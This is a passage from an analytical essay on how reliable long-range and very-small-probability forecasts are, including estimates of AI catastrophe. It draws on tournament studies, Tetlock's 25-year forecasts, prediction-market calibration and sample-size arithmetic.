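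The overestimation may have an equally innocent cause. People tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do, so everyone might, for example, predict the group's median by going halfway between their own view and the true median. If the median for some catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, a participant who believes 40% would predict 21%, which is 19 points too high. On a short-range question where the median is also 2% and she believes 3%, she would predict 2.5%, which is only half a point too high. She would appear to misjudge people only at long range, even though she used the same method for both questions.

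This habit could also produce the link between predicting others well and giving low risks. A participant who believes 0.1% would predict about 1% and be off by only one point. When errors are measured in percentage points, people with very low estimates will be close to a low median, while people with high estimates can miss it by a lot. So people who gave lower risks may have predicted better simply because most other people gave low risks too.

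Later results make the link seem less likely to reflect skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the questions that have resolved and beliefs about existential risk. If better forecasters did see lower risks, some correlation should have appeared. However, many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so they were not a demanding test.

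The accountability explanation also fits poorly with the finding that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Searching for evidence to support one's views on AI wouldn't obviously raise one's estimate of nuclear war, whereas a general belief that civilisation is fragile would. Fatigue may also explain some of the failure to persuade. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten most of what he had read.

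To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary how soon participants expect someone to check their forecasts. For now, I put at least as much weight on the innocent ones.

### Early questions that bear on late ones

Tetlock and Karger have another proposal for outcomes that are decades away, which is to link them to events that forecasters will see soon. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues describe a "conditional tree". Forecasters estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 twice, once assuming that AI does well on a test of software engineering by 2030 and once assuming that it doesn't. A good early question pulls the two estimates apart and reduces disagreement within each branch, so the report scores it with an "evidence ratio":

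evidence ratio = gap between the branches' average forecasts / typical disagreement within a branch

If the averages are 10% and 4%, and forecasts within each branch typically differ by 3 points, the ratio is 6 divided by 3, or 2. If the early question is unrelated, such as whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the averages should be the same and the ratio is about zero.

Researchers can use the ratio to see which events forecasters think are informative. Those events may not be early signs of catastrophe, and a group with a shared mistaken theory could produce a convincing tree. Still, building the tree requires forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds, which giving only a probability for 2070 does not.

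### What would have to be true

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call predictions of other people's forecasts a "silver-standard" measure, which deserves trust only where it proves useful, for example by reducing noise or by predicting outcomes that researchers can check. They warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They also say nobody knows how quickly the link between agreeing with skilled forecasters and being right fades with time. They guess that it fades more slowly than ordinary forecasting accuracy.

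The case for reciprocal scoring depends on whether people who accurately predict a skilled panel's forecasts are also right about the distant future, which the three-week experiment can't show. The case for conditional trees depends on whether early events track later dangers closely enough that forecasting the early events correctly is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of the later dangers.

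The argument from decisions and vague words doesn't require good calibration. A badly calibrated number can still help an official set priorities, provided that more likely threats tend to get higher numbers. But forecasters must be able to rank threats this way at long horizons and below 1%. If they can't, writing "0.01%" instead of "remote" makes a disagreement easier to see without making anyone better informed about the risk. Tetlock and Karger make a correspondingly modest claim, arguing that their methods would be worth the money even if they improved foresight only one to five years ahead.

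## How accuracy changes when forecasts look further than a year ahead

Researchers have a lot of evidence about forecasts a few months ahead and some about forecasts three to five years ahead. One small study covers forecasts up to 25 years ahead.

### Within a year

The largest check of calibration comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average. The paper excluded superforecasters, so its results describe well-educated amateurs who got regular feedback.

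On average, the forecasters gave a 65.4% probability to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives the figure as 3%.) Volunteers who worked in teams and had an hour of training were overconfident by less than 1 point.

Calibration was excellent overall but worse at the extremes. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. In the other 16%, something happened that the forecaster had given a probability of zero. Extremely confident forecasts did worst when made early in a question's life. Certainty was a bad idea on most of these questions because the tournament avoided events that looked very likely or very unlikely. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that good calibration at 60% carries over to 0.1%.

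Superforecasters seem to lose accuracy more slowly than other people as the horizon grows. In a 2019 review of the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reproduced a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports. It measures discrimination by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as guessing. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline after the first year, though he says nobody can know from these data.

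Some of the apparent loss of accuracy at longer horizons in the chart comes from the form of the questions, because many tournament questions ask whether something will happen *by* a certain date. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a coup in some country has a 5% chance of happening each month. A year before the deadline she should say 46%, and her expected Brier score is about 0.25. If there is still no coup with a month to go, she should say 5%, and her expected score is about 0.05, a fivefold improvement even though she has learned nothing about what causes coups.

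### Three to five years

Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from specialists in politics and economics and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One typical question was whether the majority party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later. Another was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

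Specialists struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. Both groups became less accurate as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome.

The book did not show that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, or that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, though many people read it that way. Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that "long-term" in the book usually meant three to five years. By 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. Tetlock encouraged the second misreading when he wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015), with the journalist Dan Gardner, that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". That is true,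 but accuracy can decline towards chance and remain well above it. When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller drop than he had expected.

Calibration was worse at longer horizons. According to Moore and colleagues, the experts in Tetlock's book were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points when they made long-term forecasts in their own fields. People making short-term forecasts outside their fields were overconfident by only about 3 points. The two groups also differed in expertise, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole gap. Tetlock's experts also had no training in probability and little feedback, whereas the later volunteers had both training and feedback.

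### Up to 25 years

Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters a few questions about the much longer term in 1988 and 1997. These questions were something of an afterthought, because hardly anyone expected forecasters to show skill that far ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts reached their end date in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts on two topics in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

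The first topic was nuclear proliferation. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verifiable test explosion as proof. The second topic, which Tetlock added in 1997, was 40 possible border changes, including successful secessions and shifts in a border through force or negotiation. A change counted only if at least one other state recognised it.

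Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, 11 counted as proliferation specialists and 9 as border specialists, mostly because they said they had written about the subject. Everyone else was a generalist, meaning a highly educated person from another field. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues compared both groups with a rule that always forecasts the base rate. They set that rate to the frequency actually observed, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

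| Topic and horizon | How often it happened | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

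Everyone's error rises as forecasts look further ahead, but so does the error of the base-rate rule, because the events become less rare and therefore harder to predict. Between 5 and 25 years, the rule's error rises by 0.08 on both topics, the proliferation specialists' by only 0.03, and the border forecasters' by 0.09. The border forecasters' error is about a third lower than the rule's at ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. The proliferation specialists' error is still about half the rule's at that point.

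Most of the specialists' advantage was in discrimination. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, no better than the generalists' 41% and 14%. Both groups were about equally well calibrated on both topics.

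*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a short follow-up, reported the results as AUC. For proliferation over 25 years, the AUC was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. For borders, it was at least 0.75 at every horizon. So people who spent a minute on each country could still distinguish more likely changes from less likely ones 25 years ahead.

Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons than on borders because the subject is more technical. Paul Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the news will almost certainly miss things that a specialist would notice. A border war may depend more on decisions that nobody can predict. If so, whether to trust AI specialists over generalists on AI catastrophe depends partly on whether the danger comes more from technical developments,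 as with nuclear weapons, or from unpredictable decisions, as with wars, and it probably involves some of each.

### Why slow-moving subjects flatter forecasters

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. They admit that this favored the forecasters by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." In 1997 it was easy to see that North Korea was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power, and forecasters will get a high AUC on a list that includes both.

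The proliferation result also depends on only three countries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The researchers count five positive outcomes out of 42 because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Their significance tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, although a nuclear test in 1998 settles both the 10-year and the 25-year question, so the reported statistics understate the uncertainty. The specialists probably did know more, since they still beat the generalists when the researchers kept only the hard cases and added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

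The study also provides no evidence about very small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and had to enter zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. A forecaster who thought Brazil had a 4% chance of building a bomb and one who thought it had a 0.0001% chance would have given the same answer.

The researchers also extended their curves beyond the data and projected that, after slightly more than 50 years, the border forecasters would do no better than someone who says 50% to everything. This comparison makes the forecasters' skill sound more durable than it is, because saying 50% to everything is a poor strategy for rare events. It scores 0.25, which is worse than the base-rate rule's 0.17 over 25 years, and the border forecasters' score was already close to the rule's over that period.

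### What people said about nuclear war

In 1997 the same forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the closest the long-range evidence comes to a question about catastrophe.

| Horizon | Generalists | Proliferation specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 11% |
| 50 years | 30% | 29% |
| 100 years | 42% | 40% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists, who gave lower probabilities, have the better scores so far. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have had a worse Brier score for that period and the next, 0.85 against the other group's 0.73. Both groups were scored on a single run of history, which favoured lower estimates. The specialists' better record also doesn't help in choosing between the two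 groups' estimates for 2047 or 2097, because those are nearly identical.

Forecasters also had trouble keeping their probabilities consistent across time horizons. If the risk of some event is 10% in every five-year period, the risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this formula implies. The researchers suspect that these people stayed too close to their first number.

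That may be too harsh, because a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should give a lower long-range forecast than the formula does. Suppose she thinks the five-year risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Her five-year forecast is 10%, which compounds to about 41% over 25 years. But her 25-year forecast should be half of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 34%, because each five-year period without the event would be evidence that the risk is 0%. For the same reason, nobody can turn a 2030 forecast for something as poorly understood as AI catastrophe into one for 2100 just by compounding it.

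### Why older predictions don't settle the matter

Muehlhauser tried to score old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That could be true or false depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or hundreds of millions. Other forecasts were precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

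Even forecasts that can be marked right or wrong usually came without probabilities, so we can't tell how well calibrated they were. If half of a person's predictions came true, they were well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. There was also rarely a simple rule or a group of ordinary people to compare the forecasters with, so we can't tell whether their successes were difficult.

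Muehlhauser also argues that the forecasters in these exercises had little reason to be accurate, since in most cases nobody seems to have planned to check their forecasts. Few organisers assigned methods at random, so it is usually impossible to tell which methods worked. He finds it unclear how far the results apply to better-trained people forecasting other subjects. He paid for a new study of old forecasts, but it had several of the same problems.

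He also said he knew of no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all of these faults. He later added a link to Tetlock's 25-year results, which avoid several of them but cover only two subjects.

### How pooled data can mislead

Public forecasting websites avoid the problem of missing probabilities because their users have to enter a number. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists write their own questions and record their forecasts. He found that the average Brier score improved as forecasts looked further ahead. It was 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year, 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 for more than five years.

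Nobody should conclude that the 2030s are easier to predict than next month. The likelier explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. In this invented example, a forecaster answers two questions, each at two different times:

| Question | Time before the outcome | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government win a close election? | 1 month | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
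| Will the government win a close election? | 1 year | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Will a quiet border move? | 1 year | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Will a quiet border move? | 5 years | 20% | No | 0.04 |

On each question, the earlier forecast is worse. But if we average the scores across questions by how far ahead each forecast looks, we get 0.16 at one month, 0.13 at one year and 0.04 at five years. The forecaster appears to get better the further she looks ahead only because the five-year forecast is about an easy subject and the one-month forecast is about a hard one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

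In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous researcher niplav found signs of the same thing in real data from PredictionBook and Metaculus, a stricter site that publishes the median of its users' forecasts. Across all forecasts on each site, error had almost no correlation with how far ahead the forecast looked (−0.02 on PredictionBook and 0.02 on Metaculus). But among forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate.

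Comparing forecasts on the same question is much better than pooling forecasts from different questions, although deadlines that pass without the event happening are still a problem. This method also doesn't show how far ahead people can forecast. When niplav fitted curves to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing, the estimates ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the curve and the comparison.

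Dillon's more useful finding is that events on both sites happened less often than people predicted, and that the gap grew as forecasts looked further ahead. He fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using people who had made at least 25 forecasts. Under that correction, a 70% forecast should become about 64% if it looks less than a year ahead and about 49% if it looks more than five years ahead. Dillon suspects that people neglect base rates. Most questions ask whether some particular thing will happen, and he noticed that he was reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible story with many years to come true.

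This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that estimates of AI catastrophe are too high. But the correction fails for small, long-range probabilities, where it would matter most. It turns a 10% forecast for more than five years ahead into −2%, which isn't a probability. The errors in Tetlock's study also went in both directions. Over 25 years, his forecasters overestimated proliferation by about 6 points and underestimated border changes by about 3.

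### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Forecasters who know less about events further ahead can stay calibrated by moving their forecasts towards the base rate, but this makes the forecasts less useful.

The US Federal Reserve's inflation projections are an extreme case of forecasts converging on one number. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, found that the median projections of the officials who set interest rates are almost always very close to the Fed's 2% target for two and three years ahead. Steil and Schuster conclude that the projections have virtually no predictive content beyond a year, and that they show where officials want inflation to go instead of where it is likely to be.

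Calibration could survive this, as it did for Ruth, who gave the base rate for every question. If inflation ends up above 2% in 10 of the next 20 years, a forecaster who gives that a 50% chance every year will be perfectly calibrated, but with no discrimination she can't warn a business that prices are about to surge. (The Fed's officials may not manage even calibration, since inflation was far above 2% for several years after the Covid pandemic.)

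Even if researchers eventually showed that forecasters are well calibrated over long horizons, that would not be enough to show that they can identify which decades or technologies are dangerous. Unprecedented events also pose a difficulty of their own. Someone who knows little about inflation in 2029 can guess 2%, and someone who knows little about borders can rely on how often they have moved in the past. Forecasters who know little about AI catastrophe have no agreed number to start from, so two people who are equally ignorant and careful may give very different probabilities.

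### How many long-range forecasts have outcomes

The number of scored forecasts falls quickly as they look further ahead. This table shows the number of forecasts in the two main collections with published totals, counting each answer for 5, 10 or 25 years in Tetlock's study as a separate forecast.

| Further ahead than | PredictionBook | Tetlock's 25-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11,300 | 6,516 |
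| 5 years | 1,369 | 4,344 |
| 10 years | Not counted separately | 2,172 |

*Expert Political Judgment* adds more forecasts made three to five years ahead, but very few beyond that. Metaculus is still young, and *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only 8 questions on the site with a forecast made at least five years before the outcome. That number will have grown since, but niplav knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

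Even 2,172 overstates the evidence, because those answers came from at most 47 people and covered only 82 questions. The event happened in 14 cases, counting Pakistan and North Korea twice. Forecasts about the same period can also be wrong for the same reason. Dillon points out that the Covid pandemic probably upset predictions made in 2015 on many different subjects, so a thousand forecasts made in one year about the same later year may contain only a handful of independent tests.

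Tetlock's files may already contain more evidence. He also asked about matters such as defence spending and biological weapons over ten years or more, and Muehlhauser reported that all the project's forecasts would come due by 2026. The 50- and 100-year questions about nuclear war are an exception. Scoring whatever remains would be much quicker than starting a new 25-year study, although those forecasters used the same scale, which had no options between 0% and 10%.

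## What prediction markets show about distant and unlikely events

Prediction markets have produced far more forecasts with known outcomes than any tournament. Traders buy and sell contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance values the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to gain 8 cents by buying it at 62 cents, and purchases like hers push the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is below 62% can pay about 38 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event *doesn't* happen, and this pushes the first contract's price down. The price should therefore settle somewhere among the traders' beliefs, which is why newspapers report a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

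### A million forecasts

The broadest check of these probabilities is *The knowability of the future*, published in the journal PNAS in October 2026 by the psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. The group collected 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years from four platforms: Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders use real money; Manifold, where they use play money; and Metaculus, which isn't a market. The questions covered twelve subjects and events between a few hours and several years ahead.

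Overall, events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, a result the economist Tabarrok (2026) praised in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. But calibration alone doesn't show that the platforms' forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The study's main finding about horizons is that forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate after that mainly because discrimination improved. This is encouraging, but the outcome may still be close at that point. A four-week contract has only three weeks left, while a four-year contract has three years left. Pooled results also mainly reflect the most common contracts, so they could hide bad calibration among the few that run for years.

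Pooling topics can also hide errors that cancel out. The platforms gave probabilities that were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Suppose they give a 20% chance to each of 1,000 conflict events and 1,000 election outcomes, and 150 of the conflict events and 250 of the election outcomes happen. In total, 400 of the 2,000 happen, which is exactly 20%, so the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

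The group's preprint concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok quotes, omits that claim and warns of systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". An AI catastrophe would be a technology event and perhaps a conflict too, so these errors are a reason to suspect that a market would overestimate its probability. Dillon also found overestimation in long-range forecasts on PredictionBook and Metaculus. However, we can't infer from a bias at ordinary probabilities how much to lower a forecast of 0.1%.

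### How to correct a price

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and measured how far prices should move at each horizon. The method uses log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and fits a straight line:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

The intercept, *a*, shows whether prices are generally too high or too low. The recalibration slope, *b*, shows whether they are too close to 50% or too far from it. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices need no correction. If *b* is above 1, likely events are priced too low and unlikely ones too high, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias.

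For example, Le finds a slope of about 1.83 for political contracts a week before they settle. To correct a price of 70 cents, ignoring the intercept:

1. Turn the price into odds, which gives 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33.
2. Raise the odds to the power of the slope, which gives 2.33^1.83 = 4.71.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability, which gives 4.71 / 5.71, or roughly 83%.

The same correction turns a price of 10 cents into a probability of 1.8%.

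On Kalshi, the average slope across all subjects and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. A price of 10 cents therefore means about 10% in the last hour but only about 5% more than a month ahead. The slopes differ a lot between subjects:

| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to a week | Over one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
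| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Sports prices are close to calibrated when the event is less than about a month away. At longer range they are too close to 50%, nearly as much as political prices are. Weather prices in the last hour are too far from 50%, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. Unlike prices in the other categories, entertainment prices are slightly too far from 50% even at long range.

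Le's result for politics is consistent with the finding that platforms underestimate election outcomes, because the same market can have both biases. A slope above 1 means that favourites cost too little and longshots too much, while a general underestimate makes both cost too little.

The 353 million trades provide much less independent evidence than 353 million separate outcomes would, because every trade in a contract is settled by the same outcome. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in the slopes was noise. The horizon still explained about a fifth of the variation, and Polymarket prices also became more compressed at longer horizons.

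### Below 5 cents and beyond a month

Le excluded every trade below 5 cents or above 95 cents. This is sensible for measuring a slope, because a move from 1 to 2 cents doubles the odds, while a move from 50 to 51 cents raises them by only 4%. But the analysis therefore doesn't test any probability below 1%. With the average slope for contracts over a month away, the formula converts a price of 1 cent to a probability of 0.2%, but the study has no data to show whether that figure is right.

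The longest horizon in the data is "over one month", which groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have two years left. The Kalshi trades run only from July 2021 to the end of 2025, so none came more than four and a half years before a known outcome. The slope of 1.32 therefore can't show whether prices keep getting more compressed over several years.

Even a larger collection of long contracts could mislead, because only settled contracts can be scored. A contract on whether something will happen by 2035 will usually settle early only if the event happens. A researcher who collects settled contracts in 2028 will therefore have the early successes but miss most of the contracts that eventually fail, making longshots look like better bets than they were. Researchers can avoid this by selecting contracts by their original deadline and waiting for it to pass, but for distant events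 this requires the long wait that markets seemed to avoid.

### Why informed traders leave a small risk overpriced

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens in the next five years, and every informed trader knows that the probability is 0.1%. The contract should cost at most a tenth of a cent, but the minimum price on Kalshi is 1 cent, so the price there implies a risk at least ten times too high.

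An informed trader could bet against the disaster by buying 1,000 of the opposite contracts at 99 cents each. She pays $990 and expects to get back $999, a profit of $9 before Kalshi's trading fee of about 70 cents. But her money is tied up for five years, and in a savings account at 4% it would earn about $214. She is better off not making the bet, even though she knows the price is wrong. At that interest rate, the bet earns more than the savings account only if the contract settles within about twelve weeks.

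The interest also affects prices well above the minimum. This table shows when informed traders would trade a five-year contract if they could earn 4% elsewhere and cared only about expected profit. The figures ignore fees and minimum prices.

| True probability | They buy at or below | They bet against it at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.0 cents | 91.8 cents |
| 50% | 41.1 cents | 58.9 cents |
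| 10% | 8.2 cents | 26.0 cents |
| 1% | 0.8 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 0.1% | 0.08 cents | 17.9 cents |
| 0.0001% | 0.00008 cents | 17.8 cents |

Informed traders have no reason to correct a wrong price that falls between the two prices in each row, so the price depends on people who overestimate the danger, want insurance or enjoy the bet. If these people push a contract with a true probability of 0.1% up to 15 cents, informed traders can't expect to earn more by betting against them than by leaving the money in the bank.

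The last three rows matter most for catastrophic risks. Across them, the true probability falls from 1% to 0.0001%, a factor of 10,000, but the price at which informed traders start trading falls by less than a cent. A price of 10 cents is compatible with all three probabilities.

The price can also fall without any news. With one year left, informed traders would bet against the 0.1% disaster at about 4 cents, so a price of 17 cents could drop to 4 just because the deadline is closer. Someone who reads prices as probabilities would think the danger had faded.

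This explanation comes from Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's 2013 paper *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* Their model predicts that a longer wait for the outcome produces a favourite-longshot bias, and the table shows why. A true probability of 90% is near the top of its range, so mistakes mostly make the contract too cheap, while 10% is near the bottom, so mistakes mostly make it too expensive. Page and Clemen found this pattern in a large set of market prices, which were reasonably well calibrated shortly before the outcome but biased when the outcome was further away. They also found that only traders with relatively low discount rates could profit from the bias.

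Waiting costs can't explain all of the bias that Le measured, though. At the average slope for contracts more than a month from resolution, a 10-cent price corresponds to a probability of about 5%. If the interest rate were 4%, informed traders would leave such a large error uncorrected only if the contract had about 16 months to run. If they could earn 20% elsewhere, three and a half months would be enough. Political prices are even more compressed a week ahead, when the interest lost by waiting is trivial. Le lists other possible causes, including a taste for risky bets, misjudgment of small probabilities and strong disagreement between traders, but the data can't show which of them matter.

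A single low price is hard to interpret, as a market on a possible pandemic shows. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in early May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. A Kalshi contract on whether the WHO would declare an international health emergency over hantavirus stood at 7%. Together, the 5% and 7% prices imply that most such emergencies would become pandemics, although the WHO has declared several emergencies that never did.

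The interest traders gave up by tying up their money doesn't explain the 5% price well. Someone who thought the true chance was 0.1% could have bet against the event at 95 cents and expected to earn about 5% in less than eight months, twice what a savings account would pay. Perhaps informed traders thought the chance was several percent, or perhaps too few of them bet, but we can't tell which from the price alone.

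### Interest payments and play money

An exchange could remove most of the cost of waiting by paying interest on traders' stakes. If it paid 4%, the trader who bet against the disaster would earn the same $214 as in a savings account and could expect another $9 from the bet. She would then have a reason to push the price down to 1 cent.

The price couldn't go any lower, however, so disasters with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% would still have the same price. A smaller minimum price would help, but the profit from correcting a tiny error is also tiny, and other risks can easily outweigh it. A 1% chance that the exchange fails within five years and doesn't pay would eliminate the expected profit of $9. The exchange's interest rate also has to match what traders could earn elsewhere. If our trader expected 7% a year from shares and the exchange paid 4%, she wouldn't bet against the disaster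 until its price reached nearly 16 cents.

Even paying traders generous interest might not attract many informed ones. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that these markets lack features that make other markets attractive. For example, a growing company can make all its shareholders richer, but a trader can win on a prediction contract only if another trader loses.

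Play money avoids the interest rate problem in one sense, since nobody can earn interest on it, and it doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), the prediction-market entrepreneur Emile Servan-Schreiber says an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that these markets need real money. Le's data also give some reason to doubt that bigger stakes produce better prices. In political markets on Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts, though the difference was not robust on Polymarket.

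Even with play money, a five-year bet ties up points that a player could use on other questions. For a good player, that may be a bigger sacrifice than 4% interest. If she can grow her balance by 20% a year on short questions, it isn't worth her betting against an event with a 0.1% chance of happening within five years until its price reaches about 60%. Players who care more about the truth than their balance may correct the price sooner, but then its accuracy depends on their willingness to give up better returns. Many play-money questions also get very little attention. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* dropped markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed around a third of them.

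Even a trader who was certain that everyone would die within five years would have no reason to buy a contract that pays out on human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay her or spend the money. She might do better to borrow money and enjoy it now. A low price for that contract would therefore not be evidence that informed people think extinction is unlikely.

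## How much evidence it takes to test a very small probability

Market prices can't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.0001% risk, so anyone who wants to know which is right has to count how often the event happens.

### Three thousand trials or three million

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to be 95%, *n* must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3 / *p* when *p* is small.

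| Probability in each trial | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 |

A forecaster who answered one question a minute would need 50 hours to answer 3,000 questions and 25 years of full-time work to answer three million.

One occurrence of a rare event is much stronger evidence about its probability than one trial without it. Suppose Nadia gives the event a 0.1% chance in each of a long series of similar trials, and Tom gives it 0.0001%. An occurrence in any one trial is 1,000 times as probable under Nadia's figure as under Tom's. A run of 3,000 trials without the event has a 5% chance under Nadia's figure and a 99.7% chance under Tom's, so it favours Tom by only about 20 to 1. It would take about 6,900 trials without the event to offset a single occurrence.

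Someone who began by thinking Nadia and Tom equally likely to be right would be about 95% sure of Tom after those 3,000 trials. But they should still put the probability of the event on the next trial at about 0.005%, some 50 times Tom's figure, because there is still a 5% chance that Nadia is right. The XPT's question about extinction by 2030 is a single trial, so survival would favour the lower figure by only 1.001 to 1.

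All of this assumes independent trials. Imagine 3,000 questions about whether particular banks will fail this year, covering 100 banks in each of 30 countries, where the banks in a country always fail together. There are only 30 independent trials. If each bank has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of seeing any failure drops from 95% to 3%. And if one country has a crisis, all 100 of its banks fail and a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks badly calibrated.

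Weaker links between questions also do a lot of damage. For groups of *m* questions with a correlation of *r* between them, a standard formula for the precision of an average gives

effective number = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 questions are worth about 275.

### What a bad small forecast costs

Scoring rules give forecasters little incentive to estimate very small probabilities accurately. If a forecaster reports *q* when the true probability is *p*, her expected Brier score worsens by (*q* − *p*)² and her expected logarithmic score worsens by *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

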